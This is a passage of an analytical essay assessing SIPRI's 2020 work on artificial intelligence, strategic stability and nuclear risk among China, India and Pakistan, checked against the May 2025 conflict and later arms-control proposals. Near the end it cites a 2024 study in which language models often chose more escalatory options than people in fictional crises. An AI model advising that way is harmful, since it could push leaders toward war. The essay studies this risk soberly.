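He also saw ways for AI to make a crisis safer. AI could help the three countries interpret satellite images and other remote-sensing data, and so understand each other's movements. They could also monitor each other from the air under an agreement like the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. He admitted in the conclusion that their political relations gave no reason to expect this soon.

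There is also a military obstacle. Images showing India that Pakistan is not preparing to attack may also reveal where Pakistan keeps its launchers. If Sial is right about how much Pakistan depends on concealment, it would have good reason to refuse.

### Missing agreements and old interviews

The essay contradicts itself on a point that matters to its conclusion. Topychkanov lists four agreements between India and Pakistan on confidence-building measures (CBMs). Two pages later he warns that AI may make the region less stable given "the absence of CBMs or arms control" between India, Pakistan and China. He may have meant that no agreement includes all three countries, or that none provides for verification. Both complaints are reasonable, but they call for different remedies, and in either case India and Pakistan already have agreements to build on.

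His evidence on official attitudes to arms control is also old. He writes in the present tense that neither government sees a need for limits, but a footnote shows that he interviewed the officials in Islamabad and New Delhi in October 2011, eight and a half years before the volume came out. The interviews are good evidence of what officials were willing to say in 2011, but they can't show what either government thought about arms control in 2020, let alone about AI.

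### The conflict of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought their most significant armed conflict in decades in May 2025. India called its operation Sindoor. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions. They add that both sides took deliberate steps to keep the conflict conventional.

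Topychkanov places air strikes on military targets on the fourth step of his escalation ladder, together with complete mobilisation and a full nuclear alert. In 2025, such strikes took place during what SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) calls a brief conflict. This supports his warning that a crisis might not follow the steps in order.

The strikes also exposed a danger that his essay hardly discusses. When nuclear and conventional forces share a base, an attack meant to ground ordinary aircraft can look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is somewhat reassuring, but one case is weak evidence of what would happen if the strikes went on for weeks. Kristensen and Korda don't mention either side firing a dual-capable missile, so their account can't be used to test Topychkanov's older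 fear about such missiles.

The main evidence that AI played a part comes from the Indian Army. According to ThePrint, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the conflict, told reporters in October 2025 that the army had fed 26 years of data into AI to follow Pakistani military movements and choose targets, with 94 per cent accuracy. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* describes how the system put data from drones, radars and satellites on a single screen for the commander. The army also expected to have its own large language model working within six months, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025).

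If Sahni's account is right, AI played roughly the role that Topychkanov had described for the lower steps of the escalation ladder, and India used it in targeting sooner than readers of Roy's essay might have expected. Her forecast about the most critical systems could still hold, because this was conventional targeting.

The accuracy figure comes from the army itself and doesn't directly concern Pakistan's nuclear forces. Even if India could find and destroy 94 per cent of 50 nuclear launchers, which is a generous assumption, three would survive on average, and each may be able to destroy a city. But Sial's point about perception applies here, because Pakistani planners can't inspect the Indian system, and public boasts about its precision give them a reason to assume the worst.

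The physical evidence of drones also comes from one of the combatants. India's Press Information Bureau, the government's news office, listed Turkish-made drones, quadcopters and commercial drones among the weapons India had recovered. The wreckage shows that drones took part, as Topychkanov had expected, but it does not show that any of them chose its own targets.

In May 2025 both countries also used cyber operations in active fighting "for the first time", according to SIPRI's yearbook as quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). In 2020 Topychkanov had wondered who would want to use cyber attacks to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states. The fighting suggests his question was too narrow, since both governments had their own reasons to use them once it had begun. Roy and Sial had feared something worse, that someone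 would feed false data into military systems and so start or escalate a war. None of these accounts of the fighting describes that or a false nuclear alarm.

### Readier weapons and faster air defences

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had about 620 nuclear warheads, India 190 and Pakistan 170. China had added about 20 in a year and India about 10, while Pakistan's total had stayed the same.

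A change in readiness matters more than these totals for the risk of false alarms. SIPRI now counts 12 Indian warheads as deployed, the first time it has done so for any of India's warheads (Outlook Business, 2026). Kristensen and Korda think India may have begun to place a small number on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. They infer this partly from the patrols and from India's practice of storing missiles in sealed canisters. The Indian government has not acknowledged the deployment (IMPRI, *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*).

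Sial predicted in 2020 that putting nuclear weapons at sea would end Pakistan's separate storage of warheads and missiles. Pakistan's sea-based weapons are still in development and testing, and India seems to have taken this step first. Submarines are hard to find, so India has less reason to fire their missiles in a hurry on a doubtful warning, but their warheads no longer have the safety margin that separate storage gave. South Asian Voices (2026) argues that India's changing posture is mainly a response to China, but that it also lets India compete with Pakistan in taking risks during a crisis.

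There is still little public evidence about AI in nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems around the world. They note an assumption that it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, rather than helping to choose targets or make decisions in a crisis. This fits Topychkanov's forecast, though secrecy around these systems makes it hard to check.

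SIPRI's February survey found signs that India uses AI in manufacturing its nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles, but Indian diplomats refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with its author. The survey found more signs of AI use in China, including in radars and early-warning platforms. It also lists the CJ-10, a dual-capable Chinese cruise missile, among systems with autonomous or swarming functions. The CJ-10 is the closest match to the dual-capable autonomous platforms Topychkanov fears, but a cruise missile that steers itself is much less novel than a patrolling drone that might be carrying a nuclear weapon.

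Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, places the danger in conventional forces instead. In her scenario, one side blames the other for a drone strike it didn't carry out, or a radar misidentifies an aircraft. Automated air defences respond within seconds, and the fighting spreads before political leaders can intervene. Some of the equipment already exists, and in February 2026 the Pakistan Air Force finished an exercise that combined AI-enabled operations with strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. The rest of the scenario is inference. Khan cites the May 2025 crisis to show how quickly a crisis can intensify, but she gives no evidence that AI sped it up.

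Even so, a war is more likely to start in the way she describes than in the way Topychkanov feared most. Her scenario requires only the kinds of air defences and drones that both countries are already adopting, and it could begin while nearly all their nuclear warheads were still in storage. There would also be more chances to stop the escalation, because someone would still have to decide to turn an air battle into a nuclear war.

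## What he and his co-authors proposed, and what states have done

Two Sri Lankan contributors to SIPRI's 2020 volume proposed different remedies for these dangers. Yanitra Kumaraguru, who lectures in law at the University of Colombo and coordinates Sri Lanka's Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Malinda Meegoda, a researcher at the Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute in Colombo, also favoured global restrictions but concentrated on smaller agreements between China, India and Pakistan. Topychkanov, who edited the volume, mostly sided with Meegoda.

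### A ban or smaller steps

Kumaraguru's ban would cover the development, production and use of these weapons. Human control would require an operator to understand the situation, have enough time and information to make a legal and ethical judgement, and be able to step in immediately before the weapon uses force. Merely approving the machine's suggestions would not count. Kumaraguru's reasons are mainly moral and legal. A machine can't feel the gravity of killing, and it may misinterpret a child picking up a weapon from the roadside. Kumaraguru was prepared to negotiate outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties had discussed the subject since 2014 but decide by consensus, which lets a handful of countries block a treaty.

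Such a ban would apply to armed robots that choose their own targets on a disputed border, or to a nuclear-armed underwater drone that did the same. It would do little about the false alarms that worried Topychkanov, because early-warning software doesn't attack anything and so would not be covered.

Meegoda borrowed two measures from Moscow and Washington. One was nuclear risk-reduction centres, permanent offices through which governments exchange notifications and can ask about events that look threatening. He worried that an armed group might disable a civilian or military facility with a computer virus, and that the victim would blame a neighbouring state. Through a centre, India could ask Pakistan about such an attack at once, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

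His other model was the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea, which sets rules to keep the two navies' vessels from colliding. Topychkanov wanted a South Asian version to cover autonomous weapons too. That would take new rules, because a drone can't answer a radio warning unless someone has designed it to. Submarines would be even harder to cover, because no navy is likely to give away their positions to avoid a collision.

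Topychkanov objected to a ban on autonomous weapons because nobody had settled how to verify it and because neither India nor Pakistan found a ban on developing and producing them attractive. He suggested that governments could announce deployments in advance and keep the weapons to agreed places. But a country that had given up autonomous weapons would have no deployments to announce, so these steps would suit a treaty that limits the weapons better than one that bans them. He also thought a ban might do without verification at first, like the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. That treaty is a discouraging model because no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

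His judgement of Pakistan now looks too sweeping. In May 2024 Pakistan submitted a paper on the elements of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that Pakistan's paper lists restrictions on how the weapons operate and calls for national oversight and investigation. A state risks little by proposing a treaty that others are likely to block, but Pakistan is at least willing to argue publicly for legal limits.

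Topychkanov preferred to start with more openness about military AI research and a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine, in which AI might be one topic. This is more realistic than a ban, but his own evidence shows that a dialogue may achieve little. China, India and Pakistan already took part in Track 2 dialogues (unofficial talks between experts and former officials), and China and India held their ninth official defence and security dialogue in 2019. The participants kept avoiding discussion of nuclear weapons and new technologies.

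### Whether a ban can come before the weapon

Topychkanov also wrote that nuclear arms control had never restricted a technology during research and development. Governments had usually acted after testing, deployment and use, when they could see what to limit.

Article V of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is an exception to this. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The exception is narrow because both countries had already tested interceptors fired from fixed sites, so the negotiators knew what kind of weapon they were restricting. The United States also interpreted the ban on development as starting only with field tests of a prototype, because neither side could see inside the other's laboratories.

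Kumaraguru's precedent was the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which pre-emptively banned their use and transfer. The protocol doesn't refute Topychkanov, because it isn't a nuclear agreement. It is also a weaker precedent than Kumaraguru needs, because it doesn't ban countries from developing the weapons.

A weaker version of Topychkanov's claim still holds. Nuclear arms control has restricted the development of weapons when negotiators could describe what was banned and each side could watch for tests of it. A ship-based interceptor meets both conditions. Software that lets an existing drone choose its own targets is much harder to describe in a treaty, and a drone that has it may look the same as one that doesn't.

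### The joint report of June 2020

Two months after the South Asian volume, SIPRI published the project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman et al., 2020), which Topychkanov wrote with four colleagues. They surveyed military AI in eight nuclear-armed countries, leaving out Israel because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and drew on workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. This method brought out regional differences well, but it couldn't overcome secrecy. Topychkanov and his co-authors acknowledged that governments had published little about AI in their nuclear forces and that any assessment of its effects was speculative.

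They found that the effect on stability depends on which country gains the technology. A weaker country that uses AI to protect its forces has less reason to fire early. But if a stronger country uses AI to find submarines, its weaker rival may fear losing its deterrent. The rival might then put its weapons on higher alert, drop a promise not to use them first or, less plausibly, automate its launch procedure. Sial's point about perception implies that some of this could happen before the technology works.

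The authors saw several ways for AI to reduce the risk. It could give leaders better warning, predict equipment failures and help them rehearse crises in simulations. It could also help inspectors search satellite images and check seismic records for signs of a secret nuclear test. But these systems need large amounts of good data, which are hard to define and collect for disarmament. A cheating government could try to feed them false data. Inspectors might also be unable to explain how a system had reached its conclusion, which would make it easier for a country accused of cheating to dispute the finding.

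Workshop participants disagreed about whether something like the false alarm of September 1983 could lead to nuclear war. Some feared that automation bias would lead officers to check a machine-learning system less than they checked earlier systems. A Russian expert answered that such incidents "actually happen all the time", and that countries with weapons on alert therefore compare several systems before they act. Others doubted that a poor or insecure country, such as North Korea, would be so careful.

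In the joint report, Boulanin and colleagues were less worried about South Asia than Topychkanov had been in his own essay, where he warned of false alarms and of drones that a rival might take for a nuclear attack. They did not think the drone scenario was credible there yet, because India and Pakistan were only beginning to acquire armed drones and had kept their air strikes of February 2019 from escalating. They also thought a false alarm was unlikely to lead to nuclear war outside a deep crisis, partly because reportedly neither country had deployed nuclear weapons. Some of these reasons are now out of date. Drones were used in the conflict of May 2025, and Kristensen and Korda think India may have begun to keep a few warheads on a submarine.

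Topychkanov and his co-authors found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use, and thought that political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. They also considered it too early to determine AI's net effect. SIPRI's press release has a less cautious headline, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*. Topychkanov's comment in the release is closer to the report. He warned against overestimating the danger, but added that "we also must not underestimate the risk of doing nothing".

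### What the authors asked governments to do

Boulanin and colleagues wanted nuclear-armed countries to agree on what the risks were, be more open about their plans for AI, and work together on AI safety, especially on ways to test machine-learning systems. They also wanted these countries to explore how AI could help with arms control, and they wanted concrete limits on AI in nuclear forces.

Some of the safeguards they proposed need no treaty. They recommended keeping early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the only link. They also recommended that no country decide to launch based on a single source, and that warning systems use different kinds of sensor and different algorithms, with any algorithms that learn from data each trained on different data.

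Some invented numbers show why the data matter. Suppose two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in 100 million days. But if they learned from the same data and the second repeats a tenth of the first one's errors, it will happen about once in 100,000 days, a thousand times as often. Officers who took agreement between the two systems as proof of an attack would greatly underestimate the risk of a false alarm.

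Topychkanov and his co-authors didn't think human supervision was enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents even though it had human operators. They concluded that more automation often requires more training, because operators need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong.

The boldest limit they considered was a legal ban on fully automated nuclear command, an idea that made all the workshop participants uncomfortable. To verify it, inspectors would have to read the code of another country's command system, which no nuclear-armed government is likely to allow. The authors therefore suggested that the ban might do without verification, like the 1972 convention on biological weapons. That convention is a worrying precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme.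 Russia would also have to explain whether the ban covered Perimetr, which Topychkanov says can start a retaliation without anyone's approval. An unverified ban could still make it embarrassing for a government to boast of such a system, but it wouldn't assure a rival that none existed.

### Promises of human control

Governments have gone furthest on human control. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It covered human control over actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". At an international summit on military AI in September 2024, those three states and Pakistan endorsed a Blueprint for Action that included human control over nuclear decisions. Two months later Presidents Biden and Xi stressed the same principle when they met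 in Lima.

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI reported in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that by June 2025 just over half of the nine nuclear-armed countries had explicitly said they would keep human control. In October Su and colleagues wrote that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had yet to take a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces had said in December 2024 that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which is some reassurance about the present but doesn't commit Russia to keeping a person in that role.

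The existing promises are vague because governments have not agreed on what human control means or fully specified which actions humans must control. If human control means control of only the final order, a government could keep its promise while software assessed the attack and drafted the response. The 2022 joint paper is better on this point because it mentions the actions that inform a decision, which ought to include early warning.

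Some countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself. Their officials questioned it when the United States sought support for a declaration on military AI in 2023, and the final text left it out. In private, they worried that it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. They have a point, since the promise only limits who may start a nuclear war. But it addresses a separate danger, and a government that makes it could also promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

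In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues thought the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, was the only UN body likely to produce results. It can appoint groups of experts and draft non-binding resolutions that can establish norms. Member states have since given the UN their views on autonomous weapons, which the secretary-general summarised in a 2024 report. Many wanted operators to be able to interrupt or deactivate a weapon, while Russia considered any notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate. In October 2025 Su and colleagues were still suggesting that the First Committee or the Conference on Disarmament could start a study of the nuclear question.

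Another obstacle to the regional dialogue Topychkanov wanted is that India and Pakistan are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes it harder to involve them in multilateral discussions. Su and colleagues found that, apart from Pakistan's endorsement of the Blueprint, both countries had mostly considered military AI without explicitly connecting it to nuclear weapons.

### Weapons outside the promises

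Chernavskikh and Palayer were more concerned about AI outside nuclear forces, where a promise about launch decisions has no effect. For example, software that advises commanders in a conventional war may shorten the time they have to think, or lead them to believe that an enemy is about to attack. Leaders could then face a nuclear decision with a distorted picture of events. The two researchers cite a 2024 study in which language models often chose more escalatory options than people did in fictional crises. Those models are old now, so the study is poor evidence of what current ones would choose. But a better model wouldn't necessarily remove the danger, because officers may check its advice less.

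Topychkanov and his co-authors had little reason to consider such advisers in their 2020 report. They covered only narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, and expected general-purpose AI to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future.

The other danger is that autonomous conventional weapons could find and destroy nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer expected large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but thought smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, were in more danger. In the clearest case so far, AI-guided drones from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged Russian strategic bombers and early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025, according to Su and colleagues. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and its remaining forces could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack. Pakistan has fewer nuclear weapons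 to lose and would have less time to decide how to respond. An adviser to its prime minister said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

Su and colleagues proposed measures that resemble both Meegoda's and Kumaraguru's. They wanted rules of conduct for military AI modelled partly on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. They also suggested an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which no country is yet thought to have in operation. The ban would be far narrower than Kumaraguru's, but Russia would have to give up Poseidon or put it under human control. They added that the ban might need to include every autonomous weapon able to carry a nuclear warhead, so that governments couldn't evade it by calling a weapon conventional. That would address Topychkanov's fear of ambiguous drones,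 but China, India and Pakistan would then have to give up some conventional weapons as well.
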